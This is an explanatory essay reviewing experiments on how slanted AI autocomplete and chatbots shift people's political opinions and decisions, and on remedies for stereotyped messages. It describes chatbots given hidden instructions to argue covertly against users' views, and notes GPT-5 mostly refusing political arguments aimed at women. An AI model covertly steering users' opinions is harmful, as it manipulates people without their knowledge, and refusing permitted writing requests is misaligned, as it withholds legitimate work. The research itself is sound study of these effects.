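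In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another received suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and in favour of testing, and could press tab to accept them. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. The survey afterwards included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

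On a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone.

The fixed list had a weaker effect, though Dolan gives no figure for it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant influences people partly by leading them to put its views into their own writing. That is plausible, but repetition and timing could also explain some of the difference, since the list appeared once, before the essay, while the suggestions kept appearing during it.

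About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This comparison isn't randomised, because people chose whether to accept the assistant's words. However, in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, these users started further from its position than average, and the comparison would understate its effect on them.

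In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions favored the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant types "In my view", and the assistant adds that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

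People who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier answers towards the assistant's side, and people who wrote alone did not. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 result because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But both experiments measured opinions soon after the essay, so they don't show how long the shift lasts.

Few people noticed the slant. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The question about balance was slightly flawed because it required one answer for both qualities, and a one-sided argument can be reasonable. Jakesch and colleagues used the same wording in their experiment, where 10% of people whose assistant agreed with them disagreed that the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, compared with 30% of people whose assistant disagreed with them.

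### Chatbots with a party slant

A chatbot can also influence decisions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats play the mayor of a city and divide money among four services. Participants submitted a first budget to GPT-3.5, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final one. The researchers had instructed the model to be liberal, conservative or neutral, but did not tell participants.

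The study treated education and welfare as liberal priorities, and public safety and veterans as conservative ones. The table gives the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose model leaned towards the other party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
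| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Democrats and Republicans each moved about 8% of the budget towards the other party's priorities. Some of this could have happened with any chatbot, so the comparison with the neutral model matters more. Democrats' changes differed significantly from those under the neutral model for education and veterans, and Republicans' for education and public safety. The other four differences could be due to chance.

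About half the participants asked the model what it thought of the budget. Like the people who followed hiring recommendations, they may have deferred to advice on an invented task without changing their political views.

The same people discussed two obscure issues with the model and gave their opinions before and after each conversation. One was an issue that usually appeals to conservatives, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage. On issues of this kind, Democrats who talked to the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift, compared with Democrats who talked to the neutral one. Republicans who talked to the liberal model had about 2.2 times the odds of a more liberal shift. The conservative model had no clear effect on Republicans, perhaps because they already agreed with it.

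The other issue was one that usually appeals to liberals, such as building more multifamily housing. The conservative model reduced support in both parties, with odds ratios of just over 4, while the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral model had itself made both parties more favourable. A chatbot that explains an unfamiliar policy can therefore change opinions without being told to persuade, so the neutral group is not a baseline for what people would have thought without a chatbot.

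Fisher and colleagues also compared how the models argued about the budget. They found no significant difference in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values or authority, but the models emphasized different considerations. The conservative model, for example, focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices. A model can slant a conversation just by choosing which reasons to give, and the two messages to the brother and sister differed in the same way.

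### When warnings help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in participants' opinions. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

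Fisher and colleagues found something similar without warning participants. Of those who used a slanted model, 54% recognised the slant, and the researchers found no sign that it influenced them less than it influenced the rest. But people who spot a slant may differ in other ways from those who don't, and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference in influence.

Telling people that a machine wrote the text doesn't seem to help either. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not change how persuasive policy messages were. But these labels only identify the author and give readers no reason to suspect a one-sided argument.

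Warning people before they talk with a chatbot can reduce how much it changes their opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot that usually argued against their views. Some first read a short notice that developers or users can prompt models to persuade and that models may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no further detectable difference.

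DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, told some of their 2,144 participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, then had it argue against an economic misconception that each person held. The strongest version of the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Most of the persuasive effect remained, which was arguably good in this case because the chatbot was correcting errors.

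The results may differ because a person can argue with a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who got the strongest warning wrote more and pushed back harder. Someone using autocomplete is writing their own essay and has no chatbot to argue with, so they can do less in response to a warning. No experiment has tested this explanation.

The autocomplete experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from warnings. Suppose it divided its 1,097 people equally among four groups (no assistant, an assistant with no warning, a warning before and a warning after), or about 274 per group. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.3 points and the correlation between earlier and later answers was 0.7, the formula used earlier gives a smallest detectable difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. A shift of half a point would be about 0.38 standard deviations, so the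 experiment would probably have detected the effect of a warning that halved the shift (0.19), but not one that cut it by 28% (0.11).

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and paid people to write or talk about it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

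- 1,422 people had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people had the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people had the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind about basic income.

The chatbot had secret instructions to raise the subject only where it fitted, such as in a conversation about jobs or taxes, and to make the argument in one or two sentences. It could do this at most once per conversation. Participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, but they chose what to talk about.

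| Measure of opinion | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a 5-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just under 0 to 0.069 standard deviations, and the effect is significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers had specified in advance. The interval for the payment of $1,500 a month runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, and the interval for the open conversation runs from 16.9 to 24.9.

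The 21 points were measured immediately after the conversation. Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. How much of the 21 points would have remained is therefore unknown.

Participants who received covert argument were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and trying to persuade them (by 0.13), and less willing to keep using or recommend it (by 0.11). A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people but also lose more users.

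### Why autocomplete moved people further

The autocomplete assistant shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as much as the open conversation and ten times as much as the covert argument. The questions were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but it helps narrow down the possible explanations.

The choice of model is an unlikely cause. Velez and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in an earlier test each moved opinions on basic income by more than half a standard deviation in a single conversation. Participants' resistance cannot explain much either, because the covert and open chatbots both always argued against a person's existing view unless the person was neutral.

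Part of the difference is that many people never received the covert argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention. This was despite two features that the researchers added midway to prompt more talk about the economy. The instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the average effect on them was

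$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ standard deviations}$$

This is twice the overall effect but only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The mentions themselves must have been weaker in some way.

The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and they appeared while the user was trying to do something else. More mentions didn't seem to increase the effect. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of users with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect was no larger in the first group. The difference was only about one brief mention, so the result is weak evidence of what ten or twenty more would do.

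Timing probably matters too. The autocomplete and open-conversation studies both surveyed people immediately after they encountered the text. Among people who had a suitable opening for basic income within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the average. The researchers did not randomise who had such an opening, so this result only hints that timing matters.

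Finally, autocomplete users wrote about the issue themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an AI shift from coming up with ideas to judging and developing the AI's. People may also infer what they believe from what they have just written, or adjust their opinion to match it. The fixed list had a weaker effect, which suggests that writing contributes to the change in opinion. But the open conversation changed opinions about as much without an essay, so attention and timing may account for most of the difference.

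An experiment could separate these causes by giving three groups the same arguments about one issue, one group through autocomplete, one through a passing mention and one through an open conversation. Each group would answer the same questions immediately afterward and again a month later.

The distinction affects who is most exposed to slanted persuasive messages. A campaign worker who drafts climate messages with a model spends time on the argument, much as the essay writers did. A voter who glances at one of those messages is closer to the users of the covert chatbot. Islam's climate messages were about 50 words long, close to the length of the median covert mention, but they were entirely about energy. The model might therefore change the sender's opinion more than the recipient's.

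### What a small shift adds up to

Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". A chatbot could in principle sway that many. If 2 million voters in a state used the same chatbot, and it covertly favoured one side of a ballot question for eight weeks, an average shift of 1 percentage point, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, would change 20,000 people's answers. That average already includes users who never see the argument.

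Two things reduce the total before anyone votes. Opinions drift back, and voters hear from the other side. The number of changed votes is then

$$V = N \times s \times d \times (1 - c)$$

where *N* is the number of users who vote, *s* is the average shift, *d* is the share of the shift that remains on voting day and *c* is the share that opposing messages cancel.

A pilot study by Velez and colleagues gives a rough value for *d*. They paid people to discuss social media's effect on mental health with a chatbot for about a week, and instructed the chatbot either to defend social media or to give a balanced account. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.173 standard deviations at the time, 0.101 three weeks later and 0.027 after about nine weeks, when the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. So about 58% of the effect remained after three weeks and 16% after nine. *AI Weakens,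 But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also reports effects that lasted up to 21 days, though on people's confidence in their views.

No comparable evidence gives a value for *c*, so the last column below simply assumes that opposing messages cancel half the shift.

| When the covert argument stops | Changed votes without opposition | Changed votes if half the shift is cancelled |
|---|---|---|
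| Voting day | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Three weeks before | 11,700 | 5,800 |
| Nine weeks before | 3,100 | 1,600 |

Each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so even 5,800 switches could decide a very close result. But the estimated shift is so imprecise that the 20,000 figure could be anything from 74,000 in the intended direction to 32,000 in the opposite direction. The calculation also treats a survey answer as a vote. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

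Open conversations have a much larger effect per person, but few people have them. If 1% of the 2 million voters had one just before voting, and it moved them by 21 points, 4,200 votes would change. Real use may be even rarer, since Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

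The value of *c* depends on whether popular chatbots lean in the same direction. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research that finds a left-wing slant in models' writing on US politics. If most chatbots share this slant, their effects won't cancel out, though campaigns, friends and news outlets might still offset them. If two equally popular chatbots lean in opposite directions, each could move 10,000 of its million users without changing the overall vote, even though the two groups of users had moved further apart.

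## Reducing the bias and checking the result

To try to reduce bias, a user can change the request, a company that deploys a model can change its system prompt, and a developer can change the training. The main audits of persuasive messages tested none of these remedies, and Pauli and colleagues put mitigation outside the scope of their study. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related tasks, such as writing reference letters or working out whom a pronoun refers to.

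### Leaving the trait out of the request

A user can ask for a message to "my sibling" instead of "my sister". This should remove the gap that paired prompts measure, if nothing else in the request reveals the sibling's gender. GPT-4 gave nurses and web developers different investment advice even when the prompt didn't state anyone's gender, and a name is usually a stronger clue than a job. The user can replace a name with a placeholder and fill it in afterwards, but a pasted email thread may contain many other clues.

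In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested a related method, in which a model first works with neutral placeholders and only then sees the original words. They gave models sentences that mention two occupations and asked which one "he" or "she" referred to. Their bias score is the absolute difference between how often a model picks an occupation after a male pronoun and after a female one, averaged over 40 occupations. Llama 3 8B scored 27.8% without the method and 5.7% with it, although its accuracy on unambiguous sentences fell from 94.9% to 90.3%. The method changed the pattern of bias much less in a Mistral and a Falcon model.

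Leaving a trait such as gender out of the prompt gives men and women the same message, but that message may still suit one group better. Leaving the trait out also removes fair tailoring, such as the anatomical details in a cervical screening leaflet. It is usually better to replace the group label with a fact about the reader, such as her wish to work in Lisbon.

### Writing one message first

Another approach is to write one message for everybody and then justify each change made for a particular group. The versions then share the same facts, reasons and request except where someone has justified a change. For example, the solar-panel message for older people could add a line about grandchildren, but it would have to keep the figures.

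Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on persuasive messages. It probably doesn't make messages much less persuasive, since people in the donation experiments rated generic posts as highly as correctly tailored ones. The user should supply the justifications, because a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any change. The shared message also needs checking, since a stereotype in it would reach every group.

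### Telling the model to avoid stereotypes

The easiest remedy for a deployer is an instruction, which can go in the system prompt for every user. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) tested one on biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters, telling three models to "ensure that you display no biases in language agency across gender or race". A classifier labelled each sentence as agentic or communal. The researchers subtracted each group's percentage of communal sentences from its percentage of agentic sentences, and used the variance of these differences across groups as the bias score.

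| Model and text | Gender bias, before → after | Racial bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, biographies | 38.1 → 29.6 | 47.8 → 14.1 |
| ChatGPT, reviews | 22.3 → 15.5 | 19.4 → 34.9 |
| ChatGPT, letters | 43.6 → 3.2 | 8.0 → 51.4 |
| Mistral, biographies | 60.3 → 19.0 | 30.0 → 22.9 |
| Mistral, reviews | 36.6 → 122.5 | 48.3 → 16.5 |
| Mistral, letters | 59.1 → 69.9 | 7.9 → 47.2 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 37.1 → 34.7 | 26.8 → 58.7 |
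| Llama 3, reviews | 68.3 → 10.8 | 85.5 → 9.3 |
| Llama 3, letters | 44.9 → 23.7 | 26.3 → 20.3 |

Wan and Chang conclude that such instructions fail and frequently make bias worse. Their overall score, which also covers combinations of race and gender, rose in five of the nine rows. But gender bias fell in seven of them, so the instruction often reduced gender bias while another kind of bias increased. In ChatGPT's letters, gender bias nearly vanished and racial bias rose sixfold. Variance exaggerates both changes because it squares the differences between groups. The underlying gender gap shrank to roughly a quarter of its size, and the differences between races grew to about two and a half times their size.

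An average can also hide an overcorrection. ChatGPT's gender score for reviews improved, but among White professors a 5.6-point lead for men became a 16.8-point lead for women. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the texts describe people rather than address them, so newer models writing to someone, such as a sister, may respond differently.

More recent tests mostly use pronoun tasks. Sivakumar and colleagues found that asking Llama 3 8B to explain or revise its stereotyped answers raised its bias score slightly, to between 29% and 30%. Telling it that most people in each stereotyped job belong to the other gender (most flutists are men, most drummers are women) lowered the score to 9.3%. Irrelevant sentences such as "all people are alive" left it at 28.9%, so the improvement came from the content of the instruction. In a request for a persuasive message, though, an invented counter-stereotype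 might produce a message based on the opposite stereotype.

*DR.GAP* (2025) presents a method that adds automatically generated reasoning to the prompt. The method reduced gender bias on pronoun tasks by 33% to 61% across six models, while a rival method sometimes increased it. *Auto-Search and Refinement* (2025) reports that hand-written instructions against bias lowered the quality of responses, and proposes a program that searches for better wording.

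### Comparing versions before sending

A user who has mentioned the reader's gender can request the same message for the other gender and read the two side by side. The comparison should reveal a missing fact or a weaker request, but it is less reliable for tone because the raters in Pauli and colleagues' audit barely agreed about individual pairs. General alertness doesn't seem to be enough either. Students who used a biased career assistant noticed nothing unusual, and warnings did not protect people who used slanted autocomplete.

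To compare two versions of a message, the user can list the facts, reasons and request in each, which works better than relying on an overall impression. The user can then ask whether the version written for a brother would also suit a sister. A single pair of versions may differ by chance, but that matters only to someone auditing the model. If the sales figures are missing from the email to a female boss, the user needs to put them back whatever the cause.

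Replacing words such as "woman" is not enough, since it hardly changed the pattern of differences in Pauli and colleagues' audit.

### Changing the tuning or the training data

Developers can try to change the model's default behavior, but in results so far, such changes have easily had unintended effects. Tuning OLMo 7B turned its underrepresentation of women in occupations into overrepresentation. Removing Reddit from another model's training text reduced racial bias on one test but increased it on another.

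Sivakumar and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning reduced the stereotypes a little. The bias score fell from 40.9% to 34.1% for Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% for Falcon. The occupations kept almost the same order, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98.

Newer methods aim at the stereotype itself instead of a fixed list of biased words. In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) represent stereotypes as concepts and target the statistical link between those concepts and a model's output. They report that this reduced gender bias in three models on several kinds of test, while performance on unrelated tasks remained competitive. It is still unknown whether the method would put the career argument back into a message to a sister.

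### Answering a stereotype with a counter-stereotype

If a stereotype has already reached readers, a model could write a reply to it. Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, tested this with 1,247 people in the United States. Everybody read ten short exchanges in the style of social media. For one group, all ten were about neutral topics such as hiking. For the other three groups, five of the exchanges began with a stereotype about women, such as that they are bad at science, and the groups saw different replies:

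- a neutral reply
- a reply by ChatGPT that the trait occurs in people of any gender
- a reply by ChatGPT with facts against the stereotype, such as women's share of science degrees

Participants then took an implicit association test. A higher score means they sorted words faster when women's names shared a key with family words than with career words.

Neither kind of reply made a significant difference overall. The results by age and gender look more dramatic:

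| Participants | Implicit bias after factual replies, compared with neutral topics |
|---|---|
| Over 35, all | Lower (p = 0.01) |
| Women over 35 | Lower (p = 0.03) |
| Men over 35 | Lower (p = 0.08) |
| Men of all ages | Lower (p = 0.08) |
| Women aged 35 or under | Higher (p = 0.09) |

Kiritchenko and colleagues call all five differences significant, but that is true only at a threshold of 10% instead of the usual 5%. They compared two kinds of reply with the neutral topics in eight groups (men, women, younger people, older people and the four combinations), which makes 16 tests. Dividing the usual threshold by 16 gives 0.3%, and none of the differences passes. The smallest subgroups also had only about 77 people for each kind of exchange, enough to detect an effect of 0.45 standard deviations but not a modest one. The finding that factual replies backfire with young women therefore justifies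 another experiment but doesn't justify withholding facts from them.

Participants rated both kinds of reply at about 64 out of 100 for effectiveness, and these ratings did not correlate with their implicit bias. Women showed more implicit bias than men but agreed less with openly sexist statements, so which group appears to need the remedy more would depend on the measure used.

The experiment used only five replies, and nobody retook the tests later. Those replies argued with an explicit insult, so the results provide little evidence about counter-stereotypical messages, such as an invitation that appeals to a sister's ambition. Counter-stereotypical advice did reverse people's choices in the experiments with strangers' faces, but only while they could see the advice.

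### How to check a remedy

A remedy that narrows one gap may have damaged the messages or moved the bias elsewhere. A check can look for both:

1. **Rerun the same paired prompts.** Use the same model version and settings with and without the remedy, and add requests that leave the trait out.
2. **Try an irrelevant instruction of similar length.** If it narrows the gap as much as the remedy does, the remedy's content was not responsible.
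3. **Report each group's result as well as the gap.** Otherwise a gap that closed because everyone got less looks like a success.
4. **Test whether the messages still inform and persuade.** Count the facts from the request that survive, then measure what readers do, such as donating. A rating of persuasiveness is a weaker substitute.
5. **Look for bias that has moved.** Repeat the test for race, age and combinations of traits. Score tone, content and refusals separately.

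In an invented example, employees at a company give a model their sales figures and ask it to write emails requesting a pay rise. The company tries two ways to reduce bias in the emails, and readers rate the strength of each email's case from 1 to 7.

| | Male bosses get the figures | Female bosses get the figures | Gap | Rating, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 5.1 / 4.4 |
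| Instruction to avoid stereotypes | 25% | 22% | 3 points | 3.6 / 3.6 |
| One email first, then justified changes | 91% | 88% | 3 points | 5.1 / 5.0 |

Both remedies cut the gap by nine-tenths, but the instruction made every email bland, and women now get the figures much less often than before. The bland emails would even look fairer by odds ratio, at 1.18 compared with 1.38 for the other remedy, because odds change quickly when a percentage is close to 100. Readers need the separate percentages and the ratings to tell which remedy worked.

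The number of emails needed depends on the claim. If the instruction cut the gap from 30 points to 3, about 75 emails per gender in each condition, with and without the instruction, would usually be enough to show that the gap had shrunk. This estimate uses the earlier formula for the proposed training study. But the remaining gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points, and narrowing that to 5 points would take about 550 emails per gender.

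Islam's index needs care when reused this way, because a remedy could improve the score by swapping a single hedge for "will".

### The EU's rules on political advertising

The UK rule on gender stereotypes concerns what an advertisement shows, whereas the European Union's 2024 regulation on political advertising mainly concerns who paid for an advertisement and how it reached its audience. The EU regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission.

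Anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertisements must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained explicit consent for that purpose. The regulation also bans profiling that uses special categories of data, which in EU law include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not among them, so a party could still send men and women different messages about energy if they had consented. The regulation separately bans targeting people known to be at least a year below voting age.

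Advertisers must disclose which groups they targeted and whether AI helped to target or deliver the advertisement. This disclosure rule doesn't mention AI used to write the text. Advertisers must also assess the risks to fundamental rights every year and publish the results. A paired-prompt test would fit well in that assessment, though the regulation doesn't require one.

The most useful part for detecting biased tailoring may be a public repository that will keep online political advertisements and their targeting details for seven years. Researchers could use it to compare versions that no single voter would see together. The Commission adopted technical rules for the repository in April 2026, and a pilot opened for voluntary use on 12 October, as The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports.

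There may be fewer advertisements to compare because Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025, citing "unworkable requirements" in its statement *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Google also left the market, according to *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) by Who Targets Me, which monitors political advertising. Who Targets Me argues that the EU should have limited its regulation to transparency and checks on advertisers. It also points out that mainstream German parties had relied on these platforms far more than the far-right AfD, which accounted for 2.75% of spending before the 2025 federal election.

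A platform's own ban on political advertisements doesn't remove all of them. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic enforcement failures during Hungary's April 2026 election. The Commission invited stakeholders to a meeting on 4 November 2026 to discuss clearer rules and easier compliance.

The regulation doesn't cover most tailored messages, such as an email to a boss, an invitation to a sibling or an advertisement for a savings account, so even perfect enforcement wouldn't affect them.

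### A public register of model biases

Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose regulating the models themselves. Independent auditors would run a shared set of tests on every model, covering overt and covert bias, and publish the results so that people could compare models over time. The researchers suggest several ways to give the register force:

- minimum standards that rise gradually, as they do for refrigerators
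- limits on using heavily biased models in high-stakes work
- a tax based on a model's bias and its sales or usage
- liability shared between developers and the businesses that use their models

They warn against over-regulation but don't estimate the costs. One of them, Steven Lehr, owns part of a company that works on removing bias from machine learning, though they say the company doesn't expect to profit from the article.

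The computing would be cheap. At the price Pauli and colleagues paid, scoring 10,000 pairs would cost roughly $70, plus the cost of generating the messages. Three human ratings of each pair, at an assumed 25 cents per rating, would add $7,500. Staff would cost far more, since ten people at an assumed $200,000 a year come to $2 million. They would have to keep writing new tests, because developers could train their models on the published ones.

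Mistakes could be the biggest drawback of regulation. If a standard required each model to be no more biased than its predecessor on 20 independent measures, a new model with exactly the same bias would score worse on about ten of them by chance, so the standard would need a margin for error. A tax on the gender gap would also reward developers for making every message bland, or for refusing requests, as GPT-5 mostly did with political arguments aimed at women. The register would therefore need to record refusals and message quality as well as the gap.

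Marin-Llobet and colleagues also want auditors to have access to models from successive stages of training. Auditors could then find the stage at which a commercial model starts writing differently to brothers than to sisters.
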